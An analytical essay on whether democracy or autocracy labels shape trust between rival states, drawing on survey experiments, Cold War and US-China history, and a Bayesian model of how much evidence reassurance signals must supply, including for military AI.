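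The evidence on α comes from the placebo questions. About 16 percent of respondents thought the country was likely to have a white majority when it was a democracy, against 6 percent when it was not. So the label shifted guesses about race, but few people presumed that a democracy was white. Tomz and Weeks suspect that the question prompted people to think about race. Some respondents had described the country in their own words before being asked about race, and none of them mentioned skin colour. They concede that people may avoid writing down such thoughts or may not notice having them.

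The first survey by Rathbun and colleagues tests β directly because it varied race at random. They predicted in advance that respondents would be less willing to strike a white country. The averages in their supplementary material differ by about 0.16 points in that direction, which is small enough to be due to chance.

With α at 0.10 and β at −0.16, a rough estimate of the racial path is −0.016, or about a twentieth of the total effect of −0.31. Even at the far end of β's margin of error, it would be about an eighth. For the racial path to explain the whole effect with this α, β would have to be around −3, ten times the effect of democracy itself. The estimate combines two surveys and relies on what people were willing to say about race, so it could be too low, but it would have to be far too low for race to explain most of the effect.

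In the first survey, democracy had a smaller effect when respondents knew the country's race than when they did not, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The effect fell by 19 percent, from −0.31 without information about race to −0.25 with it, averaged over white and non-white countries.

The result for white countries also counts against the theory, although Rathbun and colleagues took it as support. Tomz and Weeks point out that this reading overlooks how the added information changes people's view of the autocracy. If people assume that autocracies are non-white, learning that one is white should correct them. They would then think of both countries as white, and the effect of the label should shrink, but it stayed at −0.31.

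The second survey is harder to dismiss, because the drop from −0.56 to −0.31 just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07) and the smaller survey found a change in the same direction. But the experiment cannot separate two possible causes of the drop. Respondents may have assumed that the democracy was white until they read otherwise, or they may have made no such assumption and given a non-white democracy less credit for being a democracy. Either would involve racial bias, but only the first would mean that respondents took "democracy" to imply "white". The second would mean that an Asian or African country gains less American goodwill from democratising than a European one does.

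The evidence on ethnocentrism and language is weaker than it first appears. The effect shrank more among ethnocentric respondents, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of three comparisons. It disappeared when Tomz and Weeks measured ethnocentrism with questions about ethnic groups instead of culture. Someone who agrees that their own culture should be a role model may be thinking of its democratic institutions. The language result depends on the choice of words. With lists drawn from the US government's racial categories, words about democracy were closer to the words for Black and Hispanic people than to those for white people.

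The results from China are also hard to explain by race alone. Bell and Quek found that Chinese respondents, who have no obvious reason to spare a country for being white, were less willing to attack a democracy too. It is still unclear why more ethnocentric people in Britain and the United States reacted more strongly to the label in the older surveys. An experiment with a test of unconscious associations and enough respondents to settle the borderline result could narrow the disagreement.

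### When the democracy is a rival

Regime type may also matter less when people already regard the country as a rival. Kim, Kim and Kwak (2024) tested this in *Public Opinion, Rivalry, and the Democratic Peace* with a nationally representative survey experiment in South Korea. Like the publics of Western democracies, respondents were generally less willing to support a military strike against a democracy than against an autocracy. This reluctance was significantly weaker when the democracy was a rival.

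An earlier version of Kim and Kim (2022) raised the possibility that rivalry "trumps" regime type. The published article claims only that rivalry weakens regime type's effect, and suggests that the public's restraint may apply mainly between democracies that are not rivals. South Korea has a long rivalry with Japan, which is also a democracy. Uji, Lim and Song, who study that rivalry, regard citizens' distrust of the other country as a defining feature of such rivalries.

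The weaker reluctance may mean that South Koreans judged the rival by its record, as Indians may have done with Pakistan. It may also reflect resentment, since a person can favour striking an old enemy without believing it is more likely to cheat.

South Koreans may also understand the label differently from people in older democracies. *Public Opinion, Perceptions of Democracy, and the Democratic Peace*, a conference paper from April 2026, argues that citizens of young democracies think of democracy mainly as a set of institutions. They should therefore be more reluctant to attack a country that guarantees elections than one that guarantees liberal values. If so, two observers who agree that a country is a democracy may still expect different things of it.

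The South Korean result suggests that political change in China may disappoint Americans who hope it would end the rivalry. A democratic China that kept its territorial claims and armed forces would still be a rival, and its new institutions might gain it less trust than they would gain a country with no history of rivalry.

### How reform changes opinions of an autocracy

An autocracy can also change without becoming a democracy. Western leaders had to judge such a change when Gorbachev began his reforms, and nationally representative samples of Americans judged a similar one in three recent experiments.

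The first was run in 2021 with 3,378 people, who read about an imaginary, very conservative country in the Middle East. Critics of the country emphasised that it was not a democracy, had no free press and denied many citizens their civil liberties. Some respondents then read that the government was pursuing no reforms, and others that it was pursuing one, for instance in education, women's rights or climate policy. Average favourability towards the country was 34.7 out of 100 without reform and almost ten points higher with it.

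The second experiment was a harder test because it also varied other facts about the country, including its wealth, how repressive it was and whether it was an American ally. Its 2,204 respondents rated several countries on seven-point scales. Reform raised an index of favourability and support for trade by 0.25 points, but lowered support for boycotts and for cutting diplomatic ties by only 0.11. The smaller effect is probably more relevant to a state that wants to reassure a rival, because reassurance has to persuade people to lower their guard as well as to think better of a country.

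Some respondents also read that observers doubted the reform because of the country's history and human rights record. This reduced the reform's benefit, but some of the gain in favourability and support for trade remained. The drop in support for punishment was less durable. Respondents also liked more repressive autocracies less, whether or not they were reforming, so Americans evidently do not treat all autocracies alike.

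In the third experiment, from July 2023, the researcher compared domestic reforms, such as fairer elections or stronger checks on the ruler, with policies that benefit the world, such as work on climate change, global poverty or scientific cooperation. Domestic reforms raised the index of favourability and support for trade by 0.56 points, and global policies raised it by 0.44. Strengthening women's rights raised it more than any other single reform. Cooperating on a shared problem therefore improves an autocracy's image, though somewhat less than domestic reform does.

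The 1,317 respondents in this experiment also judged a real country, Saudi Arabia. The pattern was similar, even though many Americans already have firm opinions of Saudi Arabia, which should make a sentence about reform less influential. Reform improved attitudes, more reliably on favourability and trade than on punishment. A reform that covered women's rights and free speech had the strongest effect on favourability and trade.

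Saudi Arabia is an American partner, however, and none of the three experiments asked whether respondents would expect the country to keep an agreement. People can think better of a government for letting women drive and still doubt that it would keep an arms agreement. South Korean opinion of North Korea is closer to how people see a feared rival. Between 2017 and 2018, as President Moon Jae-in pursued a peace initiative, the share of South Koreans who trusted the North rose from 28.1 to 54.7 percent, and the share who regarded it as the greatest threat fell from 63.7 to 32.8 percent. North Korea was equally autocratic in both years. The survey cannot show which of that year's many diplomatic events changed people's minds, and their increased trust may be as mistaken as their earlier distrust.

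### A rival that everyone already knows

Americans who already know that China is an autocracy learn nothing from being told again. They also don't need to use the label to guess China's region, the race of its people or its relations with the United States, as they do with an unnamed country. An experiment that reminded half its respondents of China's political system would therefore probably find little or no effect. The same goes for reminding Chinese respondents that the United States holds elections.

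Such a result would be weak evidence that regime type doesn't matter, because both groups would have known the regime from the start. Opinion polls on China can't isolate the regime's effect either, because the prior they measure already reflects both China's regime and its record.

News about what a familiar rival has done can still change opinions of it. Dafoe and colleagues describe an experiment in which Americans read about a tense dispute with China in the East China Sea. Those who read that China had shot down an American military plane differed from the rest in how hostile they judged Chinese military intentions to be. In another version, some participants read that the plane was lost in a collision during dangerous Chinese manoeuvres, while others read about a near miss. Both groups judged China's intentions about the same. People who already had a view of China still distinguished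 a deliberate act from bad luck.

Observers can judge a rival by its conduct rather than its regime label only where they can see that conduct. On trade, Taiwan or the South China Sea, each government has a long record for the other to study. On military AI the record is short, and much of what matters happens inside laboratories and command systems that foreigners can't see. With so little evidence, observers may rely on their beliefs about democracies and autocracies, even when they otherwise know the rival well. None of these experiments tested that, but it would follow from how respondents treated a country they knew almost nothing about.

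## How leaders have judged rivals by their regimes

Regime type could matter less to leaders than to the public, because leaders read intelligence reports on a rival and many have met the people they are judging. But intelligence reports seldom establish what a rival intends, so leaders' beliefs about its regime can still affect their judgment.

Risse-Kappen (1995) argued that democracies largely create their own friends and enemies, because they infer defensive or aggressive motives from how other states govern themselves. If so, the records should show leaders inferring a rival's intentions from its institutions, and changing their minds when those institutions change. Leaders might instead respond to the rival's power, its behaviour abroad, or an interest such as opposing a shared enemy. Most historical cases fit more than one of these explanations.

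### Experiments on politicians

Renshon, Yarhi-Milo and Kertzer (2023), in *Democratic Reputations in Crises and War*, ran survey experiments on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and on six national samples in four democracies. They treated beliefs about democracies as a reputation that belongs to a whole class of states and so extends even to a country with no record of its own. They found strong evidence that such reputations exist and are widespread. Respondents also viewed democracies much more favourably in war than in crises, which suggests that a democracy may have trouble convincing a rival that it will stand firm.

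The experiments covered resolve, meaning a state's willingness to stand firm, along with other attributes and expected behaviours. Resolve is different from trustworthiness, and a state can have one without the other. A rival that expects a democracy to back down in a crisis may doubt its threats and, for the same reason, feel safer cooperating with it. The finding about crises is therefore not evidence that people distrust democracies. Because every sample came from a democracy, the experiments also cannot show what Chinese officials expect of democracies.

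More general evidence suggests that politicians respond to experiments much as the public does. Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) compared 162 pairs of results from political elites and ordinary citizens who had received the same treatment. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of automated nuclear weapons, reports that over 98 percent of those effects did not differ in direction between the two groups and almost 90 percent did not differ in size.

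The figure for size is only limited reassurance, because samples of politicians tend to be small. *Out of the Loop Again* surveyed 117 British members of parliament, too few to detect any but a large difference from the public. Its review of earlier work also mentions relatively large gaps between elites and the public on nuclear issues, the subject of most of the experiments on regime labels. Politicians also have nothing at stake when they answer a questionnaire, so the historical record is still necessary.

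### Roosevelt after Munich

In September 1938, Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Germany annex part of Czechoslovakia, hoping this would satisfy Hitler. President Franklin Roosevelt concluded afterwards that the United States should expect trouble from Germany. At first sight, he seems to have judged Germany dangerous because it was a dictatorship.

In *The Theory of Democratic Peace and Threat Perception*, Farnham (2003) found that Roosevelt did not link the threat from Germany to its regime type. He judged that Hitler had contempt for democratic processes of accommodation, in which each side gives something up to reach a settlement, and he took this contempt as a sign that Hitler's aims were unlimited. By that standard, a dictator who bargained in good faith would have seemed less dangerous than an elected leader who treated each concession as a reason to demand another.

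Farnham therefore counts the episode against the idea that democracies always presume non-democracies to be enemies. Democracy still mattered, because Roosevelt's own political norms were the standard by which he judged Hitler. In Farnham's account, Roosevelt assessed the threat mainly from Hitler's intentions rather than from German rearmament, the obvious rival explanation.

Democratic norms did not lead every democratic leader to the same conclusion. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain had also made his career in a parliament, and he had met Hitler in person, yet he negotiated the agreement that alarmed Roosevelt. Anyone who argues that democracies recognise dangerous dictatorships has to explain why the British government was slower than Roosevelt to see the danger, even though Britain was closer to Germany.

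### What Carter's advisers saw in Moscow

Yarhi-Milo's 2013 article *In the Eye of the Beholder* examines which evidence leaders and intelligence services used to judge an adversary's long-term intentions. The article and the later book, *Knowing the Adversary*, cover British judgments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American judgments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. The article draws on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials.

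Yarhi-Milo tested whether observers relied on a rival's costly actions, such as military interventions and arms treaties, or on the growth and decline of its armed forces. Neither explained the cases as well as a theory Yarhi-Milo calls selective attention, in which leaders notice evidence that fits their existing beliefs or that they have experienced vividly, and intelligence services notice what they are best at measuring.

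Officials can disagree sharply about the same regime, as they did in the Carter administration. Early in 1978, Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia expel the Somali army. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, concluded that the intervention was part of a larger Soviet plan. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were exploiting an opportunity and had stayed within the bounds of acceptable competition. Carter grew more distrustful but did not yet accept that the Soviet Union was bent on expansion.

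That June, Brzezinski set out the two positions in a report to Carter. Supporters of the harsher one thought the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was losing control, which allowed "the natural, historical, dominating impulse of the regime" to assert itself. Others thought the Soviets were acting on traditional lines and mostly reacting to American steps. The harsher position comes close to a regime-based prior, since it derives Soviet intentions from the nature of the Soviet system. But the word "historical" suggests that its supporters may have had Russia's past in mind as much as one-party rule.

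After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter said publicly that the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more dramatically than anything else during his presidency. He wrote in his diary that the Soviets "were not to be trusted". His reaction was partly personal. He had met Brezhnev in Vienna six months earlier and believed they had reached a frank understanding, so when Brezhnev claimed that the Afghan government had invited the troops, Carter took it as an insult to his intelligence. Vance saw the invasion as an aberration with a mainly defensive motive.

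The Soviet Union was an autocracy throughout these years, so its regime type cannot explain why Brzezinski and Vance disagreed, or why Carter changed his mind when he did. It might explain why all three began with fairly little trust in the Soviets. Even Vance, the least suspicious of them, considered the Soviets opportunistic, meaning that they would expand if they had little to lose by it. But three decades of rivalry could also explain this initial distrust.

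A leader's advisers can matter as much as the rival's actions. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) studied 2,685 deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. They found that conflictual decisions became more likely as hawks dominated the discussion, even after accounting for the president's own views. A rival that wants to know how Washington will judge it therefore needs to know who is advising the president.

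Yarhi-Milo shows that American intelligence agencies, unlike the officials they served, based their joint estimates of Soviet intentions mainly on Soviet military strength. In a 1978 estimate, they predicted that Moscow would stay assertive as long as it believed that its own strength was growing and the West's was declining. The CIA and the State Department's analysts considered the Soviets opportunistic, while the military agencies considered them expansionist. Despite this disagreement, the agencies that rated Soviet forces as stronger also expected more aggression.

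Intelligence agencies tend to judge a rival by its military forces, partly because missiles and divisions are easier to count than intentions are to read. In the 1980s they overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defence spending, and partly for that reason they overstated Soviet hostility. Analysts can therefore be too suspicious of a rival even when they pay little attention to its regime.

### Reagan and Gorbachev

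The end of the Cold War is the best available test of whether leaders respond to a rival's regime, because the Soviet regime began to change. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983. In Moscow five years later, he said those words belonged to another era. The table is based on Yarhi-Milo's account of how his judgment changed.

| When | What Moscow had done | What Reagan thought |
|---|---|---|
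| Late 1985 | Mikhail Gorbachev, the new leader, had met Reagan in Geneva | Gorbachev was still committed to traditional Soviet goals |
| 1986 | Gorbachev had made proposals that cost Moscow little | Attitudes were improving, but he had "no illusions" about ultimate Soviet intentions |
| 1987 | Moscow accepted unequal cuts in intermediate-range missiles | Something was changing, though he did not yet know what |
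| Spring 1988 | Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan, and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections | Soviet intentions had changed |

*The United States and the End of the Cold War* (Haas, 2007) tests possible reasons why leading figures in the Reagan and Bush administrations revised their view of the Soviet threat by comparing when they did so with when Soviet power, foreign policy and domestic politics changed. If American leaders were responding to Soviet decline, for example, their view should have softened as they saw Soviet power fall.

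Perceived Soviet decline does not explain well why Reagan left office with a much warmer view of Moscow. The American defence establishment believed through most of this period that Soviet military power was still growing. Gorbachev announced large cuts to Soviet forces in Eastern Europe in December 1988, but American assessments of the military balance did not change until late the following year, after Reagan had left office.

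Domestic reform better fits the change in American leaders' views of Gorbachev. His proposals in 1988 included secret ballots, term limits, an independent judiciary and freedom of speech. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, called them "nothing short of revolutionary in the Soviet context". According to Haas, most American leaders believed in Gorbachev's commitment to liberalism only after he proposed major democratic changes to Soviet institutions. Greater tolerance and more respect for human rights had not been enough.

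This is the strongest historical evidence that regime type influences leaders, but it concerns a narrower belief than trustworthiness. An American official could accept that Gorbachev was a sincere liberal and still wonder whether the Soviet Union would keep an arms agreement. An official could also doubt Gorbachev's liberalism and still expect the Soviet Union to keep one. Reagan signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987, months before the proposals for competitive elections, when the Soviet Union was still a one-party state. The treaty let each side inspect the other's sites, so Reagan could sign it without deciding what sort of regime he was dealing with.

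The withdrawal from Afghanistan happened at nearly the same time as the political reforms, so timing alone cannot show which mattered more. Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, thought the withdrawal meant Moscow no longer claimed a right to keep communist governments in power by force. The sacrifice abroad and the democratic reform at home both suggested that the Soviet Union had changed, and Reagan cited both.

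Reagan also put great weight on his four summit meetings with Gorbachev, whom he came to regard as a friend. He noticed when Gorbachev quietly granted exit permits to people whose names Reagan had given him. Moscow gave up little by making these gestures, but Yarhi-Milo argues that they persuaded Reagan because they were vivid and answered his personal requests. The friendship depended on these two men, unlike the reforms, which any American president would have known about. To the extent that the friendship mattered, the case is weaker evidence of how democracies in general respond to reform.

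The influence of a belief about the Soviet system is clearer in Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until late 1987, than in Reagan himself. Weinberger wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its long-term aggressive designs. In a 2002 interview, he still described Gorbachev as a committed communist. Yarhi-Milo notes that Weinberger had also met Soviet leaders less often than Reagan and Shultz had, so personal contact could explain part of the difference.

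Weinberger objected to communism, which is not the same as autocracy. Reagan likewise said Marxist-Leninist regimes tend to attack their neighbours, while his administration worked closely with non-communist autocracies such as Saudi Arabia. Gorbachev's reforms weakened both the party's ideology and its monopoly on power at the same time, and Yarhi-Milo considers it difficult, if not impossible, to separate the two in this period. The distinction between communism and autocracy matters for China, which is an autocracy run by a communist party.

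Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, gives regime type a different role in the same events, arguing that Gorbachev's eagerness to cooperate made him an attractive partner for Reagan and that his freedom from elections let him act on it. In a democracy, voters know less than their leaders about the outside world, so when a dove proposes peace with a rival, voters can't tell whether conditions favour it or whether the dove would have proposed it anyway. A hawk who proposes peace is more convincing, because hawks dislike such deals. An autocrat has less need to convince the public, so a dove in charge of an autocracy is free to pursue peace.

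On this view, an autocracy's lack of accountability makes its promises suspect, but it can also make cooperation easier to start. That cooperation is less certain to last, because a successor who faces no voters could reverse course just as freely.

Goldfien's second case is the peace between Egypt and Israel in the late 1970s. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's autocratic president, was the dove, and Menachem Begin, Israel's elected prime minister, was the hawk. Egypt was still an autocracy when they made peace, so a democracy can make peace with a long-standing enemy whose regime has not changed. But both of Goldfien's cases paired a democratic hawk with an autocratic dove and ended in peace, so they show that this pairing can work but not how often it fails or how other pairings would have fared.

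### When the threat shapes the label

Labeling a country an autocracy may lead observers to distrust it, but the distrust can also come first, if observers start using the label once they have come to see the country as an enemy. A record that shows distrust and the label together would then be misleading evidence that the label caused the distrust.

The usual example is Imperial Germany. Ido Oren's 1995 article *The Subjectivity of the "Democratic" Peace* traces how American perceptions of the country changed. According to the essay *Shifting perceptions of democracy*, Oren argues that Americans define democracy in ways that make their country look similar to states they like and different from states they dislike, and that they adjust the definition when geopolitics changes.

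From 1871, adult men elected Germany's national parliament, but the government answered to the emperor. Americans who liked Germany could emphasise the elections and the rule of law, while those who feared it could emphasise the emperor. Woodrow Wilson praised Prussian administration as a young scholar in the 1880s. But when he asked Congress to declare war on Germany in April 1917, he said that "no autocratic government could be trusted to keep faith within" a future league for peace.

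The same speech suggests that which side a country was on influenced whether Wilson called it democratic. Russia was fighting on the side that the United States was about to join, and Wilson told Congress that it had been "always in fact democratic at heart", even though the tsar had abdicated only weeks earlier.

Germany's generals had also gained power over the civilian government during the war, so an honest observer could have judged the country less democratic in 1917 than in 1887. Wilson was also making a public case for war, so what he said is weak evidence of why he wanted it. German submarine attacks on shipping would explain his decision even if Germany's constitution had played no part in it.

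Even a label that results from hostility can influence later decisions, including the terms on which a war can end. When Germany asked for an armistice in October 1918, Wilson replied that if he had to deal with its military masters and monarchical autocrats, he would demand surrender instead of negotiating peace.

If Oren is right, some of the apparent link between autocracy and distrust in the historical record arose because Americans declined to call a country a democracy if they already distrusted it. Survey experiments avoid this problem through random assignment, which historians cannot use.

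Sometimes leaders acknowledged that a country was a democracy and still treated it as a threat. Carnegie, Kertzer and Yarhi-Milo (2023), in *Democratic Peace and Covert Military Force*, note that American leaders repeatedly ordered covert military operations against fellow democracies. The secrecy suggests that those leaders expected the public to object, although the article's survey experiment found respondents more favourable to such operations than theories of the democratic peace assume. In these cases, being elected gave a government some protection from open attack but did not lead American leaders to trust its intentions.

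### Washington and Beijing in 1972 and 1989

The United States and China have moved from hostility to partnership and back without either changing its regime type. In 1963 and 1964, American officials studied whether to attack China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb. In February 1972, President Richard Nixon visited Beijing. By then China was a nuclear power, Mao Zedong still ruled it, and the Cultural Revolution, his violent campaign against supposed enemies within the party and society, had not ended.

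A shared enemy best explains the change. Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border in 1969, and both Washington and Beijing wanted a counterweight to Moscow. The joint communiqué from Nixon's visit acknowledged essential differences between the two social systems and said that countries should respect each other's sovereignty despite them. It also opposed any attempt by another country to dominate the Asia-Pacific region, and both governments understood this to mean the Soviet Union.

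The opening shows that a low prior, whatever its source, need not prevent cooperation when the interest is strong enough. The communiqué does not show that either government had come to trust the other, because two states can cooperate against a common enemy while each expects the other to leave when that enemy weakens. Nixon also had the advantage Goldfien describes, since his reputation as an anti-communist protected him from the charge of being soft on China.

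Gartzke and Weisiger (2012) argue in *Permanent Friends?* that how much attention states pay to similarities and differences in regime type depends on how common and how powerful each group of states is. In 1972, the United States and China were more concerned about a powerful Soviet Union than about the division between democracies and autocracies. The Soviet Union's collapse could have made that division more important.

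Chinese leaders became much more suspicious of the United States after 1989. Rush Doshi's *The Long Game* (2021), a history of Chinese strategy based largely on Communist Party texts, attributes the change to three events. The Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 made American political ideas look dangerous to party rule. The Gulf War of 1991 showed what American weapons could do to an army equipped much like China's. The Soviet collapse removed the enemy the two countries had shared.

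Only the protests concern regime type directly. The Chinese Communist Party feared what it called "peaceful evolution", a supposed Western strategy to end communist rule without fighting. In November 1989, Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, told a foreign visitor that the West was waging a world war without gunsmoke. Metternich had similarly feared revolutions abroad.

American behaviour gave the fear some basis. The United States imposed sanctions after the Chinese army killed protesters in June 1989, and many American politicians openly hoped that China would become a democracy. But President George H. W. Bush also secretly sent his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, to Beijing that July to preserve the relationship, so Chinese leaders had evidence of restraint as well as pressure.

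All three events took place within about two and a half years, so their timing cannot show how much each contributed. China might have come to fear the United States after the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse even if it had never faced protests. The documents show what Chinese leaders talked about, but published party texts also serve to instruct officials and justify repression. A leader who wants party members to resist liberal ideas has reason to exaggerate the foreign threat behind them.

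In 1972, Mao had little reason to think that American ideas would bring down his government, and he had an urgent reason to fear the Soviet Union. In 1989, Deng faced unrest at home, and the Soviet threat had faded. The United States was a democracy in both years, but a democracy seemed more dangerous to the Chinese Communist Party in 1989.

### The limits of the cases

The Carter years and the opening to China count against any strong version of the claim that leaders judge rivals by their regimes. They count less against the weaker claim that regime type affects how much leaders trust a rival at first. Testing the weaker claim requires comparing these cases with how the same leaders judged a democracy that behaved in the same way.

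All three cases in *In the Eye of the Beholder* involve Western democracies judging non-democracies, so they allow no comparison with other pairings of regimes. Yarhi-Milo explains that too little evidence is available on what officials in non-democracies said and thought when they judged their adversaries. She found that an adversary's ideology played no direct role in the three cases, but she did not test its role systematically.

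Documents may also understate what everyone takes for granted, because officials write memos about points in dispute. Nobody in the Carter White House disputed that the Soviet Union was a dictatorship. If Carter, Brzezinski and Vance all trusted it less for that reason, they had little reason to say so to each other.

Scholars also choose cases because something dramatic happened. Studies of Hitler, Gorbachev and Nixon's visit to Beijing over-represent moments when leaders had striking new evidence, which is when a prior has the least influence. In quieter years, officials may keep their earlier assumptions, and historians have less reason to write about those years. The cases are not independent either, since several concern the same two superpowers and some of the same people.

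The closest historical parallel to the nuclear scenario in the survey experiments is the American response to the first French and Chinese atomic tests, in 1960 and 1964. American officials disliked both programmes but considered attacking only China's. France was a democracy and an ally, while China was neither and had fought American troops in Korea a decade earlier, so this comparison can't separate the effect of regime from that of alliance, as the survey experiments could.

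## How much evidence a reassurance signal must supply

Reagan gave little weight to Gorbachev's 1986 proposals, which required Moscow to give up little, and changed his mind after larger concessions. How much a rival has to concede depends on how much the observer distrusted it beforehand and how much the observer would lose by trusting it wrongly. A short calculation combines these two factors, using the same elements as Kydd's theory of reassurance but reducing them to a single decision. The payoffs and priors are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real pair of states.

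### The trust threshold

Game theorists give standard letters to the four outcomes of the Stag Hunt, and the example values keep a trustworthy state's ranking of them.

| Outcome for a trustworthy state | Letter | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | R | 4 |
| It exploits a partner who cooperates | T | 3 |
| Both refuse | P | 2 |
| The partner exploits it | S | 0 |

Suppose that a trustworthy rival would cooperate and an untrustworthy one would not, and let q be the probability that the rival is trustworthy. A state that cooperates gets R with probability q and S otherwise. A state that refuses gets T with probability q and P otherwise. Cooperating is better on average when

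q × R + (1 − q) × S > q × T + (1 − q) × P

which rearranges to

q / (1 − q) > (P − S) / (R − T)

The left side is the odds that the rival is trustworthy. On the right, P − S is what the state loses by cooperating with a cheat, and R − T is what it gains by cooperating with an honest partner instead of refusing. In the example, the state stands to lose 2 or gain 1, so the odds must be better than 2 to 1, which makes the trust threshold a probability of 2/3.

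The threshold depends on the payoffs. A state that barely prefers cooperation to exploitation, with T at 3.9, needs odds of 20 to 1 that its rival will cooperate. The threshold falls if mutual refusal is worse than in the example because it means an arms race that frightens both sides. With P at 0.5 instead of 2, a probability of 1/3 is enough. Two officials with the same opinion of Beijing or Washington can therefore disagree about a deal because they differ on how bad the alternative is.

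### How the prior sets the bar

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. The odds after a signal equal the odds before it multiplied by the signal's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is from a trustworthy state than from an untrustworthy one. If 80 percent of trustworthy states would send a certain signal and 40 percent of untrustworthy ones would, the ratio is 2 and the signal doubles the odds. With a prior of p, the signal lifts the observer to the threshold if

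likelihood ratio ≥ [(P − S) / (R − T)] × [(1 − p) / p]

The table applies this to several priors. The third column assumes that 80 percent of trustworthy states would send the signal, and gives the largest share of untrustworthy states that could also send it while it still supplies enough evidence. In the last column S is −16 instead of 0, as it might be if the rival could use a betrayal to destroy or subjugate the state.

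| Prior | Ratio needed | Untrustworthy states that may send it | Ratio needed if exploitation is disastrous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | No signal needed | | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 40% | 18 |
| 0.3 | 4.7 | 17% | 42 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 10% | 72 |
| 0.05 | 38 | About 2% | 342 |

The observer who trusted a democracy's promise about military AI and doubted an autocracy's has a prior of 0.8 for the democracy and 0.3 for the autocracy. At ordinary stakes, this observer would cooperate with the democracy without any promise but would want fairly good evidence from the autocracy. At disastrous stakes, the democracy must supply evidence too, and the autocracy must still supply about nine times as much, because the payoffs multiply both requirements by the same factor.

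A small difference in priors matters more when both are low. Lowering the prior from 0.50 to 0.45 increases the evidence a signal must supply by about a fifth, while lowering it from 0.10 to 0.05 more than doubles that requirement. So if regime type takes only a few points off an observer's trust, the effect might hardly matter between friendly states but could still matter a great deal between rivals. The survey experiments do not show how many points it takes off, because they did not measure trust directly.

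People who write about advanced AI worry about the disastrous case. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The fear is that one state will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability large enough to let it impose its will on the others lastingly. They find reassurance very hard if an adversary is certain that such an advantage is coming, and easier if, more realistically, the adversary is unsure whether AI can produce one, whether the United States will achieve it, or whether Washington would abuse it.

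This kind of doubt also lowers the ratio the formula requires. If an observer with a prior of 0.2 sees a one-in-four chance that a betrayal would be disastrous and otherwise expects only the ordinary loss, S averages −4 and the required ratio is 24 instead of 72. That is still three times the requirement at ordinary stakes, and progress in AI could raise it again even if neither government does anything hostile.

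### When the prior stops mattering

If an untrustworthy state would never send a particular signal, the likelihood ratio has no upper limit. Seeing that signal once is enough to convince an observer with any prior above zero, whether 80 percent or 1 percent. Game theorists call this a separating signal because the two types of state behave differently. When both types behave the same way, which is called pooling, the ratio is 1 and the observer learns nothing.

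A signal can separate trustworthy from untrustworthy states only if sending it lowers their payoffs by different amounts. An untrustworthy state has the example payoffs with the top two swapped, so it gets 4 from exploiting a partner and 3 from mutual cooperation. If a signal wins over a rival who would otherwise refuse to cooperate, either type of sender gets 4 instead of 2, so either would accept a loss of up to 2 to send it. If both types lose the same amount, any loss large enough to deter the untrustworthy state also deters the trustworthy one. The signal separates them only if the untrustworthy state loses more than 2 by sending it and the trustworthy state loses less than 2. Destroying weapons might meet this condition, but burning money would not, because both types would lose the same amount.

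A larger gain from cheating makes this harder. If an untrustworthy state valued exploitation at 100, it would accept a loss of up to 98 to be believed, while a trustworthy state would still accept a loss of no more than 2. Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion about losses that a state takes up front regardless of what it does later. An aggressive state on its way to a decisive strategic advantage gains more from avoiding a preventive attack than a restrained one does, so it will accept the same loss and wait.

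Trustworthy states may also refuse to send a signal that would work. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that the best-known ways to reassure a rival hurt even honest senders, often by leaving them more vulnerable. A state can more easily show that it is ready to fight, because it can often use signals that do a resolved state no harm.

A failure to send a reassuring signal is also evidence. If 80 percent of trustworthy states and 10 percent of untrustworthy ones would send a signal, an observer who starts with a 0.5 probability that a state is trustworthy and sees no signal should lower that probability to about 0.18. Kydd found a related effect in an earlier model of arms races, *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997). When a state builds up its forces, its rivals can rationally become more afraid of it, even without psychological bias.

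No real signal perfectly separates trustworthy states from untrustworthy ones, because the observer can never be sure how every untrustworthy state would behave. If the observer allows a 2 percent chance that an untrustworthy state would send the signal for some unforeseen reason, the signal's likelihood ratio can be at most 50. That would be enough for an observer with a prior of 0.05 when the stakes are ordinary, but not for one with a prior of 0.2 when the stakes are disastrous.

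### Starting small

Kydd addresses the sender's fear by letting states cooperate on something minor before something important. In the model, which Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, two states play two rounds. In each round, both decide simultaneously whether to cooperate. The first round's payoffs are the second round's multiplied by some factor. Each state knows its own type but not the other's, and sees what the other did in the first round before choosing in the second.

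Both types lose equally when a partner exploits them, but only the untrustworthy type gives up a gain when it passes up a chance to exploit. The first round therefore separates the types only when its stakes fall in a middle range, where trustworthy states cooperate and untrustworthy ones do not. If the stakes are very small, an untrustworthy state will cooperate so it can cheat later, when it would gain more. If they are very large, a trustworthy state will not take the risk.

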